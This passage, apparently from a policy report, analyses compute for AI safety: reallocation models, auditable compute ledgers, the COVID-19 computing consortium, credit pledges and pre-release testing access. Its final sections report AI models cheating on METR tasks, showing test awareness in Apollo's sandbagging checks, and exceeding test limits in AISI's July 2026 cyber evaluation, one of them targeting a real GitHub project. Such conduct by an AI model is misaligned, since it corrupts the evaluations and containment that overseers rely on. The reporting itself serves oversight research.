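Extra compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research, the work of making models more powerful. Gan examines which source would involve the smaller sacrifice, using a model of one developer that divides all its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The shares start at 50, 5 and 45 percent, and total compute doubles every six months. With these shares, the developer takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. In the main version of the model, the danger ends when AI reaches that second level.

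The pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so halving its share of compute cuts the pace to 71 percent of what it was. Because the stock of chips keeps growing, the slowed developer has more of them for its later work and finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18.

Safety research builds up knowledge, and this lowers all later danger. In the model, half of the learning needs no compute of its own, and the other half rises with the square root of the safety share, s:

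speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

At the starting share of 5 percent the speed is 1. Doubling the share to 10 percent raises it to 1.21.

The risk is that people permanently lose control of AI. Some of this risk builds up with each month spent at a given level of capability, and some comes with each increase in capability. Slower research prolongs the first kind but leaves more time to learn before each increase. A regulator tries to minimize the total risk under two limits: customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received in the 18 months, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

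If the extra safety compute comes from customers, an 11.5 percent loss in the value of their services leaves them with 0.885², or 78 percent, of their chips, because that value also follows a square root. Their share of the developer's chips falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, and safety's share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. The probability of catastrophe drops from 75 to 57.7 percent. With the same loss of value, it drops to 51 percent if the developer uses most of the extra safety compute early in the period, starting with more than a third of all its chips.

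Taking the compute for safety work from capability research doesn't reduce customers' service at first, but customers wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the chips that become available when capability research no longer needs them. Whether customers lose more this way than by taking the compute from customer service depends on how many of those chips can serve them. The table shows the reduction in accumulated danger for each unit of service that customers lose, starting from a steady split that takes the compute from customer service.

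| Customers' share after the finish | Compute from customers | Compute from research | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (they can use all the freed chips) | 0.084 | 0.062 | customers |
| 45% (they can use none of them) | 0.084 | 0.111 | research |

Taking chips from research does as much harm as taking them from customers when customers would get 63.5 percent. A regulator who accepts a larger loss of services should take more from research, since each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last. Above a loss of about 30 percent, taking the next unit from research does less harm in both rows.

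### Promising a share in advance

Gan also tests what happens if the regulator has to fix the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. The test compares this early commitment with the best fixed split a fully informed regulator could pick from the same set, across 13 versions of the technology. In the ten versions where safety work does not also make models more capable, committing early raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points. When safety work does advance capability, the increase can reach 5.9 points, because the regulator had room to give safety a larger share than it committed to.

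This is a good answer to developers who say it is too early to promise a share. But in the version where the danger continues after the 18 months, the chosen split still leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, even though it is nearly the best fixed split. The developer in the model also has no interests of its own and does what the regulator decides, so the result doesn't show that a real company would keep its promise when it wanted the chips back.

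The advice to spend early holds only if safety research doesn't become much more productive over the period. For spending later to be better, productivity would have to rise more than threefold, and even that might not be enough. Leike's plan for an automated researcher at OpenAI depended on a large rise in productivity.

The probabilities are the weakest part of the paper. The 75 percent and 18-month figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan says the results are not estimates. Starting from 25 percent instead lowers the final risk to about 14 percent but does not change the choice of source.

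Other assumptions can reverse that choice. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, the chips should come from research in every case. Gan notes that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that its research should give up the chips. Tom's Hardware's estimate, which excludes free users, is at least 66 percent. That is still above 64 percent, but it includes internal use that may not be research. The choice also depends on how quickly extra services lose value for customers. If the value rises with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, the chips should come from research in both rows of the table. If it rises with the three-quarters power, they should come from customers. Gan calls this a choice about how to value services, so the model alone can't determine who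 should give up the chips.

### A ledger that an auditor could check

Holding a developer to a set share of compute for safety work requires better records than one week of labels. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every workload in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, who ran it and when. For research jobs, the log would include the code and data. For jobs that run a finished model, it would record which model ran and whether the results were used in training.

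The company would then convert different chips into a common unit, and AI and human reviewers would sort the workloads into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. The company would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it. In one of Dean and Larsen's hypothetical examples, capability research takes 64 percent of compute, serving customers 19, filters against misuse 4 and other research 4. The rest is idle or serves customers in ways that also feed training. OpenAI's monitoring would be listed separately, so it could not make the company's safety research look larger.

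Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capability research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a company had mislabelled 10 percent of that compute, the chance of drawing at least one mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent. If it had mislabelled 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent. The auditor would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled.

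Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would gain so much by evading it. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even during a slowdown. That would be accurate enough to confirm a large change, such as their example of capability work falling from 66 to 20 percent of compute. It may not be accurate enough to verify how much compute goes to safety research. If the error is 6 percent of the company's total compute, it is larger than the roughly 4 percent that Anthropic seems to give to safety research.

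The main objection is that the line between safety and capability work is hard to draw precisely, as Dean and Larsen admit. They count anything that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder to pass off ordinary research as safety work, but it also gives a company no credit for a project like better instruction-following, so the company has less reason to fund it under a cap on capability work.

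They want companies to publish the figures where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial reports. Anthropic now has to report to shareholders, and including its safety share in those reports would raise F, the expected penalty for breaking a promise.

### Fixed minimum shares

Several proposals would require a share of resources to go to safety. Gan cites Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project proposes minimum compute shares for customers and for transparent safety research. In its September post, Anthropic mentioned reserving resources for safety as one example of how companies could use such measurements.

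If budgets and compute moved together, Anthropic would have to raise safety's share more than fivefold, from 6 percent, to give it a third of research compute. If the 66 percent in its accounts is counted as research, safety would then get 22 percent of all Anthropic's compute, compared with 14.8 percent in Gan's steady customer-funded case.

A minimum share of compute for safety work would avoid the biggest weakness of OpenAI's 2023 pledge, because the amount would grow with the company's stock of chips. If a law set the same minimum for every developer, none would fall behind a competitor by obeying it. But the compute would still go to the developer's own safety teams, and outside researchers would need a separate promise.

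There are good arguments against a high minimum. Returns diminish, at least in Gan's model, where almost tripling safety's share speeds up learning by only 36 percent. Safety teams may also lack the people or ideas to use the chips well, as Leike worried in 2023. A company that has to give safety a third of its compute when its safety researchers can use only a tenth will be tempted to relabel other work as safety. The required share would also be the same in quiet years as in dangerous ones.

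The think tank IFP proposes a conditional rule that would avoid tying up compute before there is a reason to. Governments or companies would first work out which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. A developer that crossed one would face incentives to move resources from that research into either safety or wider use of existing AI. This has the same difficulty as the standby pledge, because someone has to decide that the developer has crossed the threshold, probably when its research has become most valuable to it. A modest permanent share of compute would at least ensure that safety researchers already had chips, and the experience to use more, when that happened.

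## Computing time given to outside researchers: the COVID-19 consortium and later credit pledges

In March 2020, the owners of some of the world's largest supercomputers began lending them for free to coronavirus researchers through the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. High-performance computing splits one large calculation among thousands of linked processors. Any researcher could apply, including those with no connection to the machines' owners. The consortium is a close precedent for an emergency pool of compute shared among competing companies.

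The consortium's members offered computing time after the emergency had started, when they already knew roughly what the researchers needed and what else their own machines had to do. A company that makes a standby pledge knows neither. The consortium is therefore better evidence of how owners behave in a crisis than of whether they keep promises made years earlier.

### How the consortium formed

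*The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes the consortium from the organisers' side. Dario Gil, the director of IBM Research, proposed the consortium to the White House on 17 March 2020, and the president announced it five days later. The founders were IBM, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, two universities, NASA, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the White House science office.

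The consortium's members could move this fast because they signed no legal agreements. Each accepted a short statement of intent saying that it would provide its computers and expertise to COVID-19 researchers at no cost, take part at its own risk and without liability to the other members, and not try to influence or restrict them. Members weren't paid for delivering or penalized for refusing, so their only reasons to deliver were their reputations and the shared benefit of ending the pandemic.

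The initial members offered more than 300 petaflops (one petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second). Within several months, the consortium had 43 members and more than 600 petaflops, including over 50,000 GPUs, the processors that AI developers also rely on. Some of these offers predated the consortium. The National Science Foundation had opened its supercomputers to coronavirus research on 5 March, and Google was already offering $20 million in cloud credits through a Harvard institute. Researchers would have had part of this compute without the consortium, but they would have had to ask each owner separately.

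### From application to machine

Applicants sent a proposal through a single website. Scientists from many organisations judged how much it was likely to help the pandemic response, whether the method was feasible, whether it needed a supercomputer, and whether the team knew how to use one. A matching committee then chose a machine for each proposal that passed. Applicants could ask for a particular system, such as one they had used before. Finally, the machine's owner put the team through its own approval process, the only stage at which anyone had to sign an agreement.

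Paul Dabbar, the under secretary of energy for science, told the trade magazine DCD that the scientific review generally took about three days, compared with about three months for a typical grant. According to Brase and colleagues, the machine's owner typically took another day or two to approve the project. The website opened on 23 March, the first proposal arrived the next day, and the first project started on 26 March. Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020) describes a University of Utah team that applied on a Sunday and was approved on Tuesday. Its leader, Thomas Cheatham, already had large allocations of computer time from the National Science Foundation. He thought the consortium helped mainly by providing immediate access, more than by the size of the award.

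The organisers built on a system the National Science Foundation already ran, which handled nearly 2,000 requests for computer time a year. Its staff set up a version for the consortium within days. An AI consortium would have no existing system to build on unless it used the same one.

Nextgov reports that by 1 July 2020 the consortium had received at least 148 proposals, approved 78 and started 68. By late 2021 it had reviewed more than 200 and supported more than 115 projects. A group at Duke University used Microsoft's cloud to simulate air flow through a ventilator shared between patients, then applied for emergency authorisation of its device. Another, at the University of Tennessee, used computer screening to find existing drugs that stopped the live virus in the laboratory, two of which went into clinical trials. But Brase and colleagues judge that the near-term effect on the pandemic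 was mixed. The projects closest to patients did worst, partly because those teams had less experience with supercomputers and partly because they could not get patient data, problems that more computing time would not have solved.

The matching committee consisted of representatives of the members that supplied the machines, so the donors took part in the release decision for every project. A member short of capacity could have steered work elsewhere without announcing a refusal, and with over 40 members, another could usually take the work.

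### How much the members lent

The 600 petaflops are the combined speed of the members' machines, not the computing time that researchers received. The COVID-19 HPC Consortium's website, *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, gives a total of 603 petaflops, which seems to count Summit, then the fastest computer in the United States, at its full 200 petaflops. But Summit also kept doing other work. Its director of science, Bronson Messer, told DCD in mid-2020 that coronavirus projects had received "hundreds of thousands of node hours" since February. A node is one of the separate computers that make up a supercomputer. Summit has 4,608 of them, so it provides about 110,600 node-hours a day. Even a million node-hours would equal only about nine days of Summit's time, spread over several months.

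The same problem arose with Japan's Fugaku, the world's fastest computer that summer. It joined the consortium with great publicity, but when Nextgov asked how much of the machine the consortium could use, the Department of Energy was still waiting to hear.

Nobody can work out a delivery rate for the consortium as a whole. Brase and colleagues explain that the organisers had no time to connect the members' machines to a common accounting system, which would have recorded how much each project used. Individual members gave figures of their own:

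| Member | What it gave |
|---|---|
| Texas Advanced Computing Center | over 30% of its computing resources early in the pandemic, for more than 50 teams |
| National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) | 2.5 million node-hours allotted on one machine, April to early November 2020 |
| NASA | the whole of the share it reserves for national priorities |
| Amazon Web Services | credits for more than a dozen projects by July 2020 |

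The Texas figure comes from insideHPC's *TACC’s Frontera HPC System Expansion for ‘Urgent Computing’* (2020) and the NERSC figure from Berkeley Lab's *NERSC Supports COVID-19 Pandemic Response* (2020). Both figures include work that reached the centres by other routes, and allotted hours are not always used. Still, the figures suggest that some members gave a great deal of computing time. NASA's contribution is the most relevant to a standby pledge, because the agency had set aside part of its supercomputing for national priorities before the pandemic and so did not have to decide in March 2020 which of its own projects to stop.

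### Who paid for it

The other members had to take computing time from their usual users. NASA normally uses its machines to simulate aircraft, the climate and space missions, and the university centres serve scientists in every field. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a US government blueprint, acknowledges that the shift to pandemic research delayed other science and engineering projects and put heavy demands on staff. Many of the people DCD interviewed were doing their consortium work unpaid, on top of their existing jobs.

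This burden fell mostly on scientists who had to wait and had no part in the decision. Lending the machines cost the agencies little. Dabbar told Nextgov that electricity, cooling and other running costs were "relatively minor" compared with the cost of building the machines, which taxpayers had already paid. The delays set back research but did not reduce the agencies' revenue, whereas similar delays would reduce an AI developer's.

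The commercial members are a better guide to how such a developer might act. Lakshmi Sharma, a product manager at Google Cloud, told DCD that the company's approach had been "serving first and business later", though she was describing only the first few weeks. Google gave one Harvard Medical School project more than 80,000 compute nodes, but neither Google nor Amazon told DCD or Nextgov what share of its capacity it gave or whether any paying customer had to wait.

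The Texas centre was the most open about its loss. Its slides from January 2021 describe the time it had dedicated to COVID-19 work as time "we can't get back" (TACC, 2021). With support from the National Science Foundation and Dell, it was adding 396 nodes to Frontera, its largest machine, which had 8,008. If the centre had given 30 percent of Frontera's nodes for three months, that would be about 7,200 node-months, which the new nodes would take a year and a half to replace. The centre got something in return, but it had given the time first, with no agreement that anyone would replace it.

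### How it ended

Members continued the work after the first urgency passed, but in November 2020 they narrowed it to projects that could help patients within about six months. Federal Laboratory Consortium's *COVID-19 HPC Consortium shifts focus to the next six months* links that window to the expected arrival of vaccines. The consortium stopped accepting requests on 1 May 2022, a little over two years after it began. Teams with active allocations kept them for the agreed period, and the consortium advised everyone else to approach the computers' owners directly or apply to ordinary programmes.

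This was an orderly way to stop, because a research team can plan around a closing date and loses much less than a team cut off in the middle of a calculation. But the organisers had expected a short-term need from the start, and it is easier for a donor to be generous when it expects its machines back soon. AI safety work may not have such an obvious end.

The lack of contracts also limited the consortium to open, publishable research, because members had not agreed on who would own the results. Brase and colleagues think this probably made it less useful to companies developing treatments. The same limit would be a bigger problem for much AI safety work, which may involve a developer's unreleased model or a way to break through its safeguards. A pool restricted to publishable research would be of little use in an emergency involving either.

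### The plan for a standing reserve

The government's blueprint of October 2021 was meant to keep what had worked and prepare the rest in advance. It proposed a National Strategic Computing Reserve, a coalition of agencies, universities and companies that would supply compute, data and experts during emergencies such as hurricanes, pandemics and chemical spills. One model for the reserve was the arrangement that lets the US military call on commercial airliners in a crisis.

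Under the plan, providers would sign agreements before any emergency, covering urgent use of their machines and either extra capacity or repayment of their costs. A programme office would run the reserve, keep the application process ready and hold at least one exercise a year. It would also write the criteria for starting and ending an activation, which the plan does not set out. A separate federal body would oversee the office, which could ask that body to activate the reserve for a crisis that met none of the criteria.

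The budget was $2 million a year for the office, $2 million a year for software to connect the machines, and a much larger sum for computing capacity. Experience at federal agencies suggested that a reserve needed 20 percent more capacity than normal work required. The government could pay for this extra capacity and let the provider use it in ordinary times, and in return the provider would commit a much larger part of its system during an emergency.

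An example shows why a provider might accept. It owns 1,000 nodes and the government pays for 200 more. In ordinary times it has 1,200 nodes for its own work. In an emergency it gives up 600 and keeps 600. If emergencies take up a share x of the time, the provider's average is

1,200 − 600x

This is above the original 1,000 if x is less than one third. The provider would be worse off on average only if emergencies took up more than four months of every year, and it would always know roughly how much it had agreed to lose.

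The arrangement is a sensible way to avoid idle chips. But the provider gets the extra capacity in ordinary times and has to give up the nodes later, so by then the capacity gives it a reason to deliver only if refusing means losing it. The blueprint called for a firm commitment but did not set a penalty. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, one of the organisations the government consulted, wanted a strict rule that providers could not opt out when their resources matched an identified need. The company also warned that a crisis might disrupt the machines in the reserve. If the owners then needed the remaining machines for themselves, this would be a form of correlated demand.

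The 20 percent would be expensive for an AI developer. A fifth of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 would have been $1.8 billion. A small reserve that was rarely activated would cost less, but safety researchers would have less compute available if several emergencies happened at once.

### What became of the reserve

Three years after the blueprint there was a pilot office, but Cohen and Patel (2024), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, describe the reserve as not yet operational. In August 2024, 20 experts, mostly from government, met to discuss how the reserve might respond to a liquid natural gas spill in the Chesapeake Bay and to an eruption of Mount Rainier. They had not settled whether it should handle large or small crises, or whether it should support research or the emergency response itself.

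Agencies need legal authority to redirect machines that Congress funded for something else, and the lack of it was a major obstacle. Cohen and Patel recommend putting this authority in place before a crisis. Formal rules for activation were also still missing. The consortium managed without either in 2020 because everyone agreed that the pandemic was an emergency and senior officials wanted quick action. In a less obvious crisis, an agency unsure of its powers would have an honest reason to delay.

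NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, lists no activity for the pilot after a workshop in March 2025. The pilot's member list contains only government bodies and none of the companies that gave compute in 2020, so the plan had not produced pledges from them. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to build an AI reserve before a crisis, because the government had a recent success to copy, experienced people and a low-cost programme office, and still had not finished the agreements.

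### Credits for science and for safety

In October 2026 AI companies made two large promises of compute to outsiders. The larger was $2.4 billion in credits and tools for the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that applies AI to scientific research. According to The Vanguard USA, NVIDIA pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. Six smaller pledges make up the remaining $400 million. The recipients are more than 15 federal agencies working on energy, health, space and other fields. The promise isn't meant for safety work, though some of the agencies' projects might help with it.

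A week later, NVIDIA committed $250 million in compute over five years to researchers in the United Kingdom for work on AI safety, according to EconoTimes' short news report *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). The researchers will study the safety of AI agents, the security of models that anyone can download, and defences against threats in real settings. The projects involve Oxford University, University College London and Imperial College.

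The announcements, as these two outlets describe them, leave most of the important terms open:

| Term | Genesis Mission | NVIDIA's UK pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI for science | AI safety research |
| Face value | $2.4 billion | $250 million |
| Period | not stated | five years |
| Yearly amounts | not stated | not stated; $50 million on average |
| How the dollar value was set | not stated | not stated |
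| Type of chip | not stated | not stated |
| Who runs the machines | not stated | UK cloud companies, not yet named |
| Priority over paying customers | not stated | not stated |

The Genesis total is hard to interpret because no delivery period is given. The companies could deliver all $2.4 billion in one year or spread it over ten, at $240 million a year. The agencies also don't know how they will divide it, so none can yet plan on a particular share.

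NVIDIA's pledge is clearer about time, but it relies on UK cloud companies to provide the computing. NVIDIA sells chips and does not compete with the large AI developers in the way they compete with each other, so it has less reason to withhold compute from safety researchers. But the cloud companies also have paying customers, and their terms with NVIDIA were not settled when it made the pledge. Whether a researcher at Oxford gets chips in a busy month will depend on those terms.

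AI researchers could already get compute from smaller schemes. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers time on government machines as well as credits and other contributions from companies. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project combines grants for alignment research with cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has run a cluster that outside safety researchers can use for free. The cluster is the most reliable of these arrangements in a shortage, because the center already controls the chips and doesn't need a donor to release them. But it is limited to the chips it has, while a cloud company could in principle supply many more at short notice.

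A useful record of any such scheme would show the chip-hours that researchers requested, the hours the donor granted, and the hours they used before the credits expired. A count of projects or grants would not be enough to judge how well the scheme delivered. The consortium, for example, could give a precise number of projects and still not know how much computing they had used.

### What a dollar of credits buys

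Companies usually announce credits at face value, but what the credits cost the company depends on how the chips would otherwise have been used. Suppose a hypothetical cloud company pledges $4 million in credits at a list price of $4 per chip-hour, enough for one million chip-hours. In a quiet year, the company has idle chips, and running one costs it $1 an hour in electricity and upkeep. The gift then costs it $1 million, a quarter of the face value.

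Then demand rises and the list price doubles to $8. The same credits now buy 500,000 hours. If customers with discounts would have paid $6 for each of those hours, the company gives up $3 million in revenue, which is still less than the face value. There is no extra running cost, because the company would have had to run the chips for those customers too.

The company may also decide that credits do not entitle researchers to displace a paying customer. Suppose only 200,000 computing hours are left over before the credits expire. Nobody else wanted these hours, so the company pays only the running cost of supplying them.

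| | Quiet year | Shortage, equal priority | Shortage, leftovers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value of the credits | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| List price per chip-hour | $4 | $8 | $8 |
| Hours the researchers can use | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Cost to the company | $1 million | $3 million | $0.2 million |

In the last column, the researchers get a fifth of the hours they expected, and the company spends a twentieth of what it announced. The company has still kept its promise, because it granted credits worth $4 million. If an AI emergency had caused the shortage, the credits would have lost most of their value just when researchers needed them.

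Real margins can be larger than in this example. Anthropic's customers paid $6.84 per dollar of cost in early 2026. If its $150 million pledge for the Genesis Mission consists of model use priced at that rate, and it has chips to spare, the pledge might cost it only about $22 million. If the agencies' requests displaced paying customers, Anthropic would give up close to $150 million in revenue. The company therefore has a reason to prefer that the agencies use the pledge in slow periods.

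A pledge in chip-hours would protect researchers from rising prices. If the invented company had pledged one million hours on a named type of chip, the shortage would have cost it $6 million in lost revenue, and the researchers would still have had all their hours. Such a pledge would be much better for the researchers, but the company would be more tempted to break it.

Over a long period, dollar credits have one advantage in that they let researchers move to newer hardware as chips improve and the price of a given amount of computing tends to fall. If the price halved by the fifth year of NVIDIA's pledge, that year's $50 million would buy twice as much computing as the first year's. NVIDIA and its partners could provide most of the benefits of both credits and guaranteed computing time by promising a minimum number of hours each quarter on a current type of chip, with a stated place in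 the queue, and adding credits on top. These terms would fit naturally in the contracts with the UK cloud companies.

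## Access for government and other outside testers before a model's release

Researchers who borrow computing time can use any suitable machine, but testers checking whether a new AI model is dangerous need that particular model, early enough for their findings to affect its release. Only the developer can give them this access. In 2023 the leading developers appeared to promise it to the British government.

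### What the companies promised in 2023

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would offer UK researchers early access to new models, according to New Statesman's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* (2023). That November he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). On the closing day the UK government announced in a press release that governments and companies had agreed a plan to test models before and after deployment.

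The plan is set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which does not commit any company to handing over a model. The participants, including ten AI companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately), "recognised the importance" of working together on testing. They did not say how long testers would have or which version of a model they would get. The plan also leaves governments to ensure that models developed in their own countries undergo outside testing. Most of the companies were American, so a developer could reasonably conclude that testing was mainly the US government's job.

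Ministers described a firmer commitment, telling the UK Parliament that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models. They also welcomed commitments to let the institute test models before deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as the companies that made this commitment, but accounts differ on whether there were three, four or ten. UKTN (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

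### One developer in four

In April 2024 Politico looked at what the companies had done since the summit. According to a newsletter by the Center for AI Safety, Politico found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with AISI before release, and that only Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without giving AISI any time to test it.

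Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to comply with American rules, which is close to what the Bletchley text implies. Others at the developers worried that testing could leak trade secrets or slow down releases. Clark's practical objection might fade with experience, but the worry about slower releases would not, because it grows with competition.

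Politico's finding shows that access was rare, but not that the companies broke a promise. In the discussion below the newsletter, one participant concluded that the companies had probably made an informal agreement and violated its spirit, but had not broken a specific written commitment. The participant reached this view partly because none of the companies had denied to Politico that an agreement existed. Another participant suspected that the only agreement was the summit text, which requires so little of companies that they could hardly have broken it.

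The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a more positive account that spring. It had tested one frontier model (one of the most advanced) before deployment, which is consistent with Politico's count, and it described "real engagement" from the leading companies. Computer Weekly reported that in May a House of Commons committee asked the government to confirm which models AISI had tested before release and whether the developers had changed anything as a result.

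*UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that by November 2024 AISI had tested 16 models in a year, including one from OpenAI. That was clear progress, but the total does not show how many tests came before a release. AISI's April 2024 exercise, for example, used models that were already public.

### The agreements with Washington

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, a small office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a framework for the office to receive major new models before and after public release. The memoranda are clearer than the Bletchley text because they name both the companies and the tester. However, Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI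 Safety Institute* that they are not legally binding.

The US and UK institutes published their first joint test in November 2024, having examined an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The model completed 90 percent of the cyber tasks that a non-expert could do and 36 percent of those at apprentice level. The testers also tried jailbreaks, or attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and obtained answers that the safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic had also worked with AISI before releasing the earlier version of the model. By the end of the year, the company had largely overcome the obstacles that made such testing "very difficult" in April.

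The US office later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts these five as all the major American frontier developers, which leaves out Meta. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the model itself could do.

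Forty evaluations is a good record for voluntary access, but outsiders can no longer follow it. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could lead to altered or muted findings. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more money and influence.

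The White House finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Until the White House publishes the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has met them.

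### What testers received

The kind of access has varied at least as much as the number of tests. In this table, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training.

| Model | Outside tester | Access before release | Version and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 (2024) | AISI | no | none supplied |
| Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | US and UK institutes | yes | tests included attacks on its safeguards |
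| GPT-5 (2025) | several organisations | yes | early checkpoints; cyber and biology testers had versions with and without safeguards |
| gpt-oss (2025) | outside assessors | review over several weeks | OpenAI's methods and results, in place of independent tests |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) | AISI | no | none supplied |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | AISI | yes | not stated by AISI's director |
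| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (22 September 2026) | AISI | reportedly no | none supplied |

OpenAI does not promise testers a minimum number of days. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which explains the terms, gives a rough length for the gpt-oss review but none for the GPT-5 tests. NIST's announcements of the US agreements do not specify a period either. A company could therefore supply a model the day before release and still meet the stated terms.

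As a hypothetical example, suppose testers need three days to set up, ten to run their tests and five to read the records of what the model did, and the developer then needs a week to fix the problems they find. The testers would have to receive the model 25 days before its release. If they received it only ten days before, they would have seven days to run tests and read records, and the developer would have no time for fixes unless it postponed the release.

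Cutting a test short can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI cyber test that let models process 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, instead of 10 million. Performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the higher limit, so a tester who had to stop at 10 million would have underestimated the danger. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, at first overestimated GPT-5.4. Its first result suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers found that the model had cheated on some tasks.

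Testers also need to see how a model reaches its answers. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models, read reasoning traces, the records of its models' intermediate steps. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model answered correctly, which was reassuring, but in 52 percent of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was being tested, which testers could not have seen from the answers alone.

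The gpt-oss review shows that access sometimes has to come with compute. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, would become if someone retrained it to do harm. Few outside organisations have the infrastructure for such experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders to review its methods. It made changes in response to their comments and explained why it rejected some suggestions. The reviewers could not repeat the experiments to check the results, but they could have tried if they had been promised compute.

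OpenAI also controls what testers may publish. Under the terms in extracts from its contracts, testers need OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything and must treat an unreleased model's output as confidential. OpenAI can therefore block a whole report, whereas a redaction right would only let it remove specified kinds of information. OpenAI says it reviews texts for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular have published their findings after such reviews. But the terms restrict testers most before a model's release, when a public warning would be most useful.

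### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

In July 2026, outside tests themselves became a danger. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models on 23 July, a week before it disclosed the break-ins at three organisations. It later resumed the evaluations.

Two days after Anthropic's halt began, AISI started a routine cyber evaluation in which models from two developers acted beyond the limits of the test. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI identified 19 such events, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Mythos 5 was also involved in AISI's July incident. So it seems that the halt either did not cover AISI or did not reach it in time.

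AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, stopped the related evaluations and contained the problem within about an hour. The next day Irregular told OpenAI that a configuration error in its own tests had given models internet access, and Irregular paused those evaluations. In both cases the tester decided to stop, and there is no sign in OpenAI's account that the company wanted the chips or staff for something else.

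AISI did not lose access to OpenAI's models for long, if at all. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September, less than six weeks after it had stopped the July tests. Its access to Mythos 5 also continued. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports new AISI experiments that recreated the incident in simulation and compared Mythos 5 with other models. Both developers helped AISI investigate, even though the episode could have made them more reluctant to work with it.

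The conditions of access may have become stricter. On 4 August OpenAI announced a review of how it approves outside requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Tighter rules would be sensible after July, but if OpenAI applies them too broadly, testers could get a model that refuses the tasks they need to measure.

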